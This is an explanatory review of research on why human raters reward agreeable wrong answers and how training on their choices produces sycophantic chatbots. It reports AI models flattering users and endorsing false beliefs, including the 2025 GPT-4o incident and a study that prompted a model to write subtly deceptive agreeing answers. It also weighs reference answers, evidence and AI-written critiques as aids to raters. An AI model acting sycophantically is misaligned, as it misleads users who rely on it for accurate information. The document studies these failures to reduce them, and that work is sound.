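# Reference answers, retrieved evidence and AI-written critiques as aids against raters' bias toward agreeable answers

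## Why raters reward agreeable wrong answers, and what help they can be given

Developers train chatbots partly on the judgments of raters, people who score or label the chatbots' answers or choose between two of them. Raters sometimes favour a wrong answer because it agrees with the user, and training on such choices can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should correct them. One proposed remedy is to give raters something to check an answer against, such as a reference answer, passages from the web, or a critique by a second model.

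Suppose a user is putting together a cookbook for her daughter. She writes that she always sears a steak first because the crust seals in the juices, and she asks for help with the wording. Her belief is false, since the crust is not watertight. One answer praises the tip, calls it the secret of every good steakhouse and writes it up nicely. The other explains that searing adds flavour but does not hold in the juices, and offers a reworded tip. A rater must pick the better answer.

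### From a choice to a trained model

The rater's pick becomes one entry in the preference data, the records of which answers raters preferred. Developers fit a reward model to these records, that is, a model that scores answers; some papers call it a preference model. In the widely used Bradley–Terry formulation the reward model gives each answer a number r, and

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

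If 60 out of 100 raters choose the steak answer that includes praise, its best-fit score is about 0.41 higher than the other answer's (the natural logarithm of 60/40). The difference is the same whatever the raters' reasons were.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how this affects a lean in the data (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In its idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one, where r is the answer's score and β is how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving the two steak answers equally often. With β = 1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the praising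 answer by 1.5, and the chatbot gives it 60% of the time. With β = 5, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.6 and the share reaches 88%, so training can turn a moderate lean among raters into a much stronger one in the chatbot. If raters lean toward correction, the same arithmetic makes corrections more likely. Training has little effect where the chatbot hardly ever endorsed the false belief to begin with.

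Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create such a gap, so choices between two flattering answers don't change it. The gap depends on the average of the log-odds, so even if agreement wins most comparisons, a few corrections that win overwhelmingly can outweigh many that lose narrowly.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the gap in publicly available reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, taking more samples increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the derivation predicts.

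Something similar seems to have happened in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company initially judged that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The clicks came from users rather than paid raters, and because OpenAI released several changes together, the episode cannot show how much the feedback contributed by itself.

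### Not knowing, and knowing but rewarding agreement

Validation bias is a rater's tendency to favour an answer because it agrees with or affirms the user (or the rater), regardless of whether it is right. If the cookbook tip had been sound, the warm answer would have deserved its vote. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) base their measurements on this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade the answers in three collections of preference data, and found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These margins are small and were often largest where agreement was appropriate. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points toward agreement in Chatbot Arena, an open platform where users vote on answers, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment,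 which gathers choices from annotators in five countries. The bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on the raters, the questions and the instructions. It still matters, because Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that unaided raters sometimes preferred a well-written falsehood to a correction.

A rater may pick the praising steak answer because she doesn't know it is wrong. She may have learned the same kitchen lore as the user, or she may have no opinion on steak and choose the answer that sounds more confident. She may also know that searing doesn't seal the meat but still pick the praising answer, because the book is a present for a daughter and the correction seems pedantic to her. Shapira and colleagues offer both explanations as conjecture and measure neither. They add that the bias should be stronger when the person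 who writes the prompt also rates the answers, since the rater's own misconceptions then enter the prompt.

The evidence that people reward agreement for its own sake comes mostly from users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants talk with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, who tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice. So at least some people can tell pleasant answers from accurate ones and choose the pleasant ones. However, the conversations were about personal matters, where there is often no clear error to overlook.

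Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer to studying factual error. They used instructions to give one chatbot four personalities. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the "objective" version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the unmodified version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet participants who discussed policy questions or revised emails with the chatbot rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. It lost approval because it was ready to contradict them, while neither sycophantic version scored significantly above the unmodified one despite the extra flattery. However, these participants were rating a conversation partner, and the accuracy figures come from the separate test. Neither experiment asked paid raters to judge a known falsehood, so how often raters knowingly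 reward wrong answers remains a matter of inference.

Both causes can affect the same rater. She may half suspect that the steak tip is a myth but not look it up because she likes the answer. We can't tell from the vote alone which cause led to it. Giving her the fact and seeing whether she changes her vote might help separate the causes, but if she doesn't change it, she may simply not have believed the fact. It would be cleaner to ask her separately which answer is correct and which she prefers.

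Still, the division helps in thinking about remedies. Search results, evidence and reference answers supply facts, which directly help a rater who lacks them. For a rater who already knows the answer is wrong, they can at most make the error harder to excuse. Changing her vote would require changing what she thinks she is rewarding, for instance by instructing her to put correctness before warmth, or by having her score accuracy and tone separately. A critique might also change her vote if it objected to the agreement itself, by pointing out that the answer confirms a false belief to please the user, who will now pass it on to her daughter. A critique that only states the fact about steak would influence the rater no more than a reference answer would.

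### The forms of help

Help for raters ranges from leaving them nearly all of the judging to leaving them nearly none. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call more directive help "leading". They varied how much of a fact-checking model's output their raters saw, from search results alone to a verdict with a confidence figure. They did not use reference answers, which are in the middle of the table because a reference answer supplies the fact but leaves the comparison to the rater.

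| Form of help | What the steak rater might see | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The query "does searing seal in juices", with links and snippets from several pages | Read the pages, decide which to trust, draw a conclusion |
| Quoted evidence | A sentence copied from a food-science page: seared steaks go on losing juice as they cook | Judge the source and work out which answer it supports |
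| Reference answer | "Searing browns the meat and adds flavour. It does not keep the juices in." | Compare both answers with it |
| Critique | "The first answer confirms that a crust seals in juices. This is a myth, and the answer should have corrected it." | Decide whether the objection is sound and how much it weighs |
| Verdict with a confidence figure | "First answer: inaccurate. Confidence: high (90%)." | Accept it or reject it |

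Retrieved evidence consists of search results and passages quoted from sources, without a verdict. A reference answer (also called a gold answer) can take the form of a description of the error, so it is closer to a critique than it appears in the table. The difference is that whoever supplies a reference answer takes it to be correct, usually because an expert wrote or checked it. A critique points out a supposed flaw, which may not exist if the critique comes from a critic model, a language model trained or prompted to write critiques.

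### Following help too far, or not far enough

Suppose a critic model writes a critique that wrongly faults the correcting answer on the grounds that crusts do seal in juices. A rater who would have chosen correctly on her own follows the critique and chooses the praising answer. This is over-reliance, which means following help that is wrong and doing worse than without it. Under-reliance means failing to use help that is right, as when she dismisses a sound critique and sticks with the praising answer.

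Researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance differently, and this affects their results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. By that definition, a rater who already believed the steak myth and then read a verdict in its favour has over-relied, even though she would have been wrong without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only people who first answer correctly and then switch to wrong advice, which requires a recorded first answer. Jain and colleagues look at cases where the help is wrong and compare assisted raters with similar raters who do the same task without help. This comparison suits rating work well because it needs no first answer from raters who see the help from the start. Their measure of under-reliance has no such baseline and counts every error a rater makes when the help is right.

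Anchoring occurs when a value or label seen beforehand pulls a rater's judgment toward it. Unlike over-reliance, anchoring may well pull the rater toward the truth. Research on advice uses a related measure, the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer toward the advice on a continuous scale. If a rater would have given the praising answer 6 out of 10, sees a suggested score of 2 and settles on 4, she has moved halfway to the suggestion. This calculation requires her own first score. If she sees the suggestion before forming a view, that score doesn't exist, and the pull can be measured only by comparing her with raters who saw no suggestion.

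### Adding up gains and losses

Whether help pays depends on how often it is right and on what raters do in either event. Let p be the share of cases in which the help is right. Then

assisted accuracy = p × (accuracy when the help is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the help is wrong).

This is arithmetic and holds for any kind of help. In an invented example with 100 answers, unassisted raters are right 80% of the time, both where the help would be right and where it would be wrong. The help is right on 80 of the answers and wrong on 20. With it, raters reach 85% accuracy on the 80 but fall to 20% on the 20, because they mostly follow it. Their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.72, down from 0.80 without help. They gain 4 correct judgments where the help is right, since they were already doing well there, and lose 12 where it is wrong.

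The gains from correct advice can also outweigh the losses from incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that they did across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time overall. In other cases, total accuracy can stay the same while raters come to follow the help much more closely. If the raters in the invented case had reached 90% where the help was right and 40% where it was wrong, they would again have scored 80%, the same as without help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns of this pattern because raters who repeat an AI's judgments give less of the independent signal that could expose its mistakes. Total accuracy alone would not show whether raters followed the help in this way or ignored it.

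Search results and quotations come without a verdict, so it is not obvious when to count them as right. Jain and colleagues sorted cases by the verdict their fact-checking model had reached, even for raters who never saw that verdict. They acknowledge that the model may reach a wrong verdict from sound evidence, and that a rater who sees only the evidence may do better than the model did.

A value of p measured over a broad set of answers may not hold for questions in which the user has stated a false belief, and if the critic model is itself sycophantic, it will tend to fail on just those questions. If p dropped from 80% to 50% there, raters who used the help as in the first example would be right only 52.5% of the time. The identity also does not separate errors by motive. A rater who believes a correct reference answer but still votes for the praising answer counts as an error on a case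 where the help was right, and so does a rater who did not believe the reference.

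## Anthropic's test of whether raters prefer agreeable wrong answers

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested paid raters on cases like the steak tip. They collected 266 common misconceptions, had a model write one answer that supported each misconception and one that corrected it, and asked the raters which was better. The raters had no help, so their choices show how people judge such answers using only their own knowledge.

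### The misconceptions and the answers

About 75 of the misconceptions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health and diet claims. GPT-4 proposed the rest, and one of the researchers checked them with web search and GPT-4. The researchers warn that a few statements may be true.

To grade the misconceptions by difficulty, the researchers asked Claude 2, then a current Anthropic model, whether each one was true, and sorted them into eight levels by the probability it gave to "true". The easiest level includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the claim that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States (California does). The levels are unevenly spaced. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims a probability below 1%, so about six of the eight levels, which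 are roughly equal in size, must lie below that mark. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's doubt is only a stand-in for a person's.

In each prompt a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The study used three kinds of answer:

- a brief correction, such as "I don't think that's right", with no reason given
- a full correction, a paragraph that refutes the belief
- an agreeing answer, a paragraph written to convince the reader that the belief is true

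For the agreeing answers, the prompt told the model to deceive subtly and avoid obvious falsehoods. The researchers then generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a preference model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the full corrections, so raters compared a highly polished falsehood with an ordinary correction. The researchers wanted to imitate what a very capable but sycophantic model might write. Raters probably do better on everyday answers, where the falsehoods are less carefully made.

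### What the raters chose

Raters saw the prompt and only two answers, the agreeing one and the full correction, and had to say which was better. Five people judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. The raters had passed a screening but received minimal instructions, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. This follows a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts judge a model's output on questions experts can answer, so researchers can check how well the non-experts do.

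The raters tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues plot the rates by difficulty level, and in the text they call the share of votes for the agreeing answer "non-negligible". Two percentages in their text describe the preference model used to train Claude 2, not the raters. The model scored the agreeing answer above the brief correction for 95% of the misconceptions, and above the full correction for 45% of the hardest ones. The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the brief correction was a bare sentence and the agreeing answer was a polished paragraph.

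The pattern of votes fits ignorance better than a preference for agreement, because raters who rewarded agreement for its own sake would have had as much reason to do so on easy claims as on hard ones. The raters were also judging someone else's belief and had no stake in it. However, the researchers did not ask them separately which answer was true, so some may have seen the error and still voted for the more engaging paragraph. Some of the hardest items are also arguable, such as the claims that "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic" and that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", so a vote for the agreeing answer on these is not clearly a mistake.

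The experiment also lacks a control for agreement itself, so it does not show how many votes the false paragraph gained by agreeing with the user. In a control, the steak user would ask neutrally whether searing seals in the juices, and raters would choose between the same two paragraphs. If the false paragraph won just as often, its persuasiveness would explain the votes. Only the extra votes it gained when the user had stated the belief would count as validation bias.

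Facts could help raters misled by a persuasive paragraph. Sharma and colleagues also mention pooling the judgments of more raters, which works only when most raters favor the correction. If each rater independently picked the correction 70% of the time, a majority of five would pick it 84% of the time. On a misconception that most raters share, where each picks the correction only 40% of the time, the majority would pick it 32% of the time, and adding more raters would make the error look more certain.

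### Agreement as a predictor of past choices

The answers in the experiment were made for the purpose. To find out whether ordinary preference data rewards agreement too, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection that Anthropic published in 2022, using the part in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

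probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal, while α is the weight of that feature. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, but with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in scores. The researchers started by assuming that every weight was close to zero, so a feature got a larger weight only if the data supported it.

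The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from fitting. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same collection, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features capture most of the information that model could use. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, which is a shift from 50% to 56%, or a weight of about 0.24.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. It stayed near the top when the researchers refitted the model on six different subsets and when they removed other features one at a time, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger predictor. Raters also favored truthful answers, so the regression alone can't show which they preferred when truthfulness and agreement with the user conflicted.

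The regression gives agreement a single weight, which averages over cases where the user was right and cases where the user was wrong. A positive weight could therefore come from raters who always reward agreement or from raters who reward it only when the user is right. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps only partly, because GPT-4 may have misjudged what was true and because the regression just adds the effects of agreement and truthfulness, without letting one depend on the other.

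### Measuring agreement by whether the user was right

In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta studied this problem by sampling up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment) and keeping those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model gave each claim a label such as valid, contested, unsupported or invalid. It also rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

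Their main measure is a margin, calculated as the share of pairs in which the rater preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which the rater preferred the less agreeable one. If a rater picks the answer that praises the steak tip over the one that corrects it, the pair counts toward agreement. If both answers praise the tip equally, the pair counts as a tie. The measure ignores how far apart the two answers are on the scale.

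| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) | More agreeable, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena have different margins only because Chatbot Arena has more ties. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters in both collections chose it 59% of the time. Raters in Community Alignment had almost no preference.

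The margins are partly justified because some of the users were right. On valid factual claims, the margins were +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they ranged from a strong lean toward agreement in Chatbot Arena (+23.4) to a slight lean against it in Community Alignment (−2.3), with HH-RLHF at +3.4.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter count that comes closer to the error at issue, flagging an answer for inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer was flagged in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer in 6.4%. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. On this count, raters slightly favoured wrongly agreeable answers in two of the three collections.

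In the remaining 80 to 87% of pairs, both answers had the flag or neither did, so no aid could have improved the choice on this point.

These figures come from a language model's judgments. When two other models graded the same answers, the margins were also positive in all three collections. But on HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two graders agreed only 54 to 61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable or whether the answers tied. The totals are therefore more reliable than the figures for any one kind of claim.

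Community Alignment also shows some of the bias. Among its annotators in the United States, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1. That figure is uncertain because it comes from 375 pairs, or 125 choices among four answers, but it is a reason not to treat the near-zero total as proof that these raters resist agreeable errors.

The Meta results also point to a problem that better rating would not solve. If most users in a collection are right, raters who vote correctly will mostly vote for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model trained on those votes may learn that agreement in general earns reward. A reference answer would not change those votes, because they are already correct. The researchers suggest checking how often each kind of claim appears in the data and reweighting it before training, so that cases where the user needs correcting carry enough weight.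 They did not test this by training a model on the three collections.

### Why the way of collecting votes may matter

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the three collections differ partly because they put raters in different roles. HH-RLHF asked crowd workers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena takes votes from people who bring their own questions and pick the answer they like. Community Alignment was built to record how values differ between countries, and its annotators may have considered their choices more carefully. The researchers did not test this explanation.

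The details of Community Alignment give it some support. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. They completed training and attention tests. For 44% of the comparisons, they explained their choice in writing, and people audited these explanations. A rater who has to justify choosing the steak answer that contains praise may notice that "it was nicer" is a weak reason.

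But the collections differ in other ways too. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all four answers to the opening prompt, and three of them were generated to differ from one another. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also be better written or more complete, and voters may have chosen it for that. The topics also differ, with users' beliefs about themselves appearing in 37% of the Community Alignment examples, 13% of those in HH-RLHF and 10% of those in Chatbot Arena. Comparing raters who wrote the prompt with raters who didn't does not help, because Community Alignment's annotators wrote many of their own prompts.

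The user's attitude also matters. When users in Chatbot Arena made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the margin was −3.5, a slight lean toward correction. On valid claims, it was +13.4 among users who seemed open to criticism and +21.8 among those who seemed to want confirmation. The voter in Chatbot Arena is normally the person who wrote the prompt, so people seem to be voting for the kind of answer they asked for.

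*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes several ways the design of a rating task can shape the votes. Words such as "helpful" mean different things to different annotators, and annotators short of time rely on surface features. When an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, annotators judge it by whichever stands out. A warm answer that contains an error is one example. The raters in the Anthropic experiment were asked which answer was "better" but not told what that meant, so they may have chosen the agreeing answer because it seemed true, more convincing or kinder.

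The simplest way to test the effect of instructions would be to show the same pairs of answers to two randomly chosen groups, asking one group which answer they prefer and the other which is more accurate. None of the three collections allows this comparison. The effect of instructions also needs to be measured separately when testing aids, because if an experiment introduces a reference answer together with a new instruction to put accuracy first, any improvement might come from the instruction.

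### When users mark down the more accurate chatbot

The two studies of preference data provide little evidence about people who can tell that an answer is wrong and like it anyway. Naveed and Fain, at Duke University, provide indirect evidence from users. They told the "objective" version of their chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini, to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. All versions scored between 53% and 55% on general-knowledge questions when no user pressed for an answer, so the objective version's large lead in accuracy under pressure came from holding its position rather than from greater knowledge.

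In the study that produced the ratings, each of the 200 participants talked with one version of the chatbot about stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, then rated it on five-point scales. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. It also scored lower than the unmodified chatbot on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). These gaps are sizeable, given that the objective version was instructed to remain respectful.

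One possible reason is that the objective version more often made participants less confident in their opinion. This happened after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the unmodified one, although the evidence for an overall difference between versions weakened once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A good argument may rightly lower someone's confidence, but that may still feel unpleasant to the person giving the rating.

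These participants were users, not trained raters, and policy questions have no reference answer, so the ratings can't show whether anyone overlooked or excused a factual error. Naveed and Fain also did not vary tone separately from agreement. They say participants may have disliked the disagreement itself or how the chatbot expressed it, and that their results do not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers.

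Developers could have corrections written more warmly, so that raters can choose an answer that is both accurate and courteous. This would help if raters object to the tone of corrections, but if they dislike being contradicted however politely, warmer corrections would still lose votes.

Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three chatbots. Participants who picked the sycophantic one were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. This suggests that they did not pick it for the quality of its advice.

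Sharma and colleagues suggest that assisting raters could reduce sycophancy, but they did not test this. We found no experiment that gave raters a reference answer, evidence or a critique while they judged answers that agreed with a user's stated mistake.

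## OpenAI's 2022 experiment with critiques of summaries

In June 2022, OpenAI published the first detailed test of using model-written critiques to help raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in summaries and gave half of the people a list of possible faults written by a critic model. None of the summaries agreed with a user's mistake. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about raters who fail to notice an error, and much less about raters who notice it and reward the answer anyway.

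### Training the critic

The researchers chose a task they call topic-based summarisation. A writer gets a passage and a question about one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and answers in at most a paragraph. In one example, the story takes place inside the video game Minecraft, but the model's summary places it in a medieval kingdom. A good critique of that summary is that it should mention the video game.

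The researchers trained a language model in rounds. Contractors first wrote questions and summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the summaries. The contractors then criticised the model's summaries, one fault per critique, and graded each fault from minor to critical. The researchers trained the model to imitate these critiques, of which there were about 15,000. Finally, the model wrote its own critiques, and the contractors made about 42,000 judgments of which ones were valid and helpful. The researchers used only imitation, whereas McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to train models that critique code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

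The result was a single model that could write a summary, estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw, write a critique, and estimate whether a critique was any good. The last estimate is the helpfulness score:

helpfulness score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Here P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether the critique is valid and helpful. Since the model learned these answers from the contractors, the score predicts whether raters would approve of a critique, and they may approve of one that is false.

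The model always produced a critique when asked, even for a perfect summary. People found its critiques helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model at the time, but clearly less often than human-written ones.

### The six conditions

The researchers had three summaries for each question: one written by their best model, one written honestly by a contractor, and one in which the same contractor deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters judged each kind with and without help. A different rater handled each of the six conditions, and none had seen the passage before. The passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those used in training, because the researchers expected help to matter more with longer passages.

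Raters had to list as many different faults in the summary as they could and rate it from 1 to 7. They had no time limit and read only as much of the passage as they needed. Raters who had help saw up to eight critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, with the scores shown. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it.

When a model had written the summary, the same model also critiqued it. The researchers hoped that recognising a mistake would be easier than avoiding it, so the model could catch its own mistakes. They found that larger models were better at critiquing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault.

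### More faults and lower ratings

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which the rater reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the summary's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

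Assisted raters listed about 50% more faults across all three kinds of summary. Most of the additional faults were minor, and most were omissions, but raters also reported a larger number of serious faults and inaccuracies.

Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. For every 100 faults that unassisted raters listed, assisted raters listed about 150, of which about 100 came from the critic and 50 were their own. The drop in raters' own critiques may be harmless, since the critic could have already listed the faults they would have found, but it could also mean that raters searched less once they had a list.

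The critiques did not noticeably slow raters down. In an earlier trial, unassisted raters found 0.74 faults per summary in 6.3 minutes, raters with four critiques found 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, and raters with eight found 1.31 in 6.3 minutes. The second four critiques increased the number of faults found by almost as much as the first four.

Ratings may have fallen because raters now took into account real faults they had overlooked. But a list of objections, each with a number attached, could also make a decent summary look poor. For ordinary summaries, Saunders and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they had no independent record of the faults. Two 2025 experiments on anchoring test this second kind of effect directly.

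### Why the planted flaws matter

The misleading summaries came with such a record, because the contractor who wrote each one also wrote down its hidden flaw. The same contractor later read the other raters' critiques to see whether any of them covered it. The two detection rates, 27% and 45%, each have a standard error of about 5 points. If these errors are independent, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A former colleague of the team, commenting in the forum post *ai written critiques help humans notice flaws*, considers this the cleanest evaluation in the paper but finds the comparison of time spent less satisfying.

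Finding more planted flaws does not fully show that raters judged the summaries better. A rater who clicked on all eight critiques without reading the passage would find every flaw the critic had found, along with every false alarm, so the contractors also judged whether each critique was valid. The share judged valid hardly changed, which means raters did not find the extra flaws by accepting a much larger proportion of bad critiques.

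The number of invalid critiques also rose with help, from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per misleading summary. The first figure is calculated from the unassisted raters' 0.62 valid critiques, which made up 73% of their total. Raters therefore gained roughly two valid critiques for each additional invalid one. That is a good tradeoff if someone checks the list afterwards, but less good if the rater's score goes straight into training.

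In two of the published samples, AI-written critiques helped the rater find a planted flaw in one case but not in the other. In the first, a contractor had added an unsupported claim to a summary about the screenwriter Andrew Birkin, that he "moved into a silver bus". The unassisted rater complained only that some details were wrong, and gave the summary 5 out of 7. The assisted rater saw a critique, with a helpfulness score of 0.87, noting that the text mentions no such move. That rater adopted the critique and gave the summary 3. In the second sample, a summary of the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury concealed that it listed only a minority of them. None of the critiques mentioned this. The assisted rater adopted an objection about the customs division, which the critic model had given a helpfulness score of 0.04, and both raters missed the planted flaw.

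Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws, and it's unclear how hard those flaws were to find. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) recommends planting flaws to test any kind of help, because a planted flaw supplies a known answer in a realistic task. But he concedes that people may plant flaws that are easy to find. A member of his audience objected that an altered answer may carry traces of the alteration, so that an evaluator detects the tampering and not the error. That would matter most if one model made the change and another was the critic.

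The experiment did not include the opposite check, in which raters see a summary known to be flawless with a critique known to be wrong. The honest summaries could not be used for this because they also had faults. The results therefore don't show how often raters relied too much on critiques.

### The comparison task that came first

Preference data come from choices between answers, and Saunders and colleagues first tried critiques as an aid to such choices, in an experiment they describe briefly in an appendix. Raters compared answers, with or without critiques to help them, and the researchers treated the pooled judgment of five unassisted people as correct. Raters agreed with this standard significantly more often when they had critiques written by people. With critiques written by the model, the improvement was small and within the noise. Raters did get faster. The researchers concluded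 that they would need far more labelling to show an effect, and they switched to having raters list faults.

The best-known positive result for critiques therefore comes from finding flaws in summaries, not from comparing summaries, which is the task that produces preference data. Human-written critiques did help with comparisons, and the test of model-written ones was too small to detect a modest benefit, so the comparison result isn't evidence that critiques fail there. Raters agreed with one another on only about 75% of comparisons, so small effects take many comparisons to detect. If critiques raised agreement with the standard from 75% to 78%, an experiment would need about 3,100 comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise from 27% to 45% on planted flaws takes only about 110 summaries in each group.

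The effect may also be smaller when raters choose between two answers, because a newly found fault always lengthens a list of faults but changes a choice only if it reverses the order of the answers. If the critic points out a minor omission in each of two summaries, the rater learns something about both but still prefers the same one. With the steak answers, the critic might describe the correction as curt and the praise as false. Both objections are fair, and the rater still has to decide that the second matters more.

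The standard would be unreliable for agreeable errors, because a majority of the five could share a common misconception. If most of them believed the steak myth, a rater who learned the truth from a critique and chose the correction would be marked wrong, and the critique would appear harmful in the results.

Other researchers that year also struggled to help people choose between two answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and a question with two possible answers. Some also saw a short argument for each answer, written by people who knew the story and earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their side. The arguments did not improve accuracy. Snippets quoted from the story did, and people were most accurate when they saw the snippets without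 the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither addressed the other's weaknesses. But when they added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), accuracy again stayed about the same.

Half of these arguments defended the wrong answer by design, and their writers tried equally hard on both sides, whereas Saunders and colleagues' critic was not meant to mislead anyone. A critic that is usually right should help a rater more than a pair of advocates would, but the rater doesn't know in advance which kind of help she has.

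Saunders and colleagues also tried attaching quotations to the critiques, so that raters could jump to the relevant place in the passage. This saved raters a little under a minute per summary but did not help them find more faults. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time. These quotations supported critiques the rater already had, whereas Parrish and colleagues' snippets gave people evidence they would otherwise have had to find in a long story under a time limit.

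### Telling that an answer is flawed and saying why

A model can give a high probability that a summary is flawed and still fail to write a critique that identifies the flaw. Saunders and colleagues call the difference between the two abilities the discriminator–critique gap. To measure it, they had the model write two summaries for the same question and kept one of them, chosen in one of two ways:

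- *By discrimination:* keep the summary to which the model gives the lower probability of a flaw.
- *By critique:* have the model write a critique of each summary, ask people how valid and serious each critique is, and keep the summary with the less serious problem.

People then judged the quality of the summaries that each method had kept. For summarisation, discrimination picked better summaries than critique did, which means the model's probabilities contained information that its critiques left out. The gap stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. Showing people eight critiques per summary improved the critique method, but it still seemed to fall short of discrimination.

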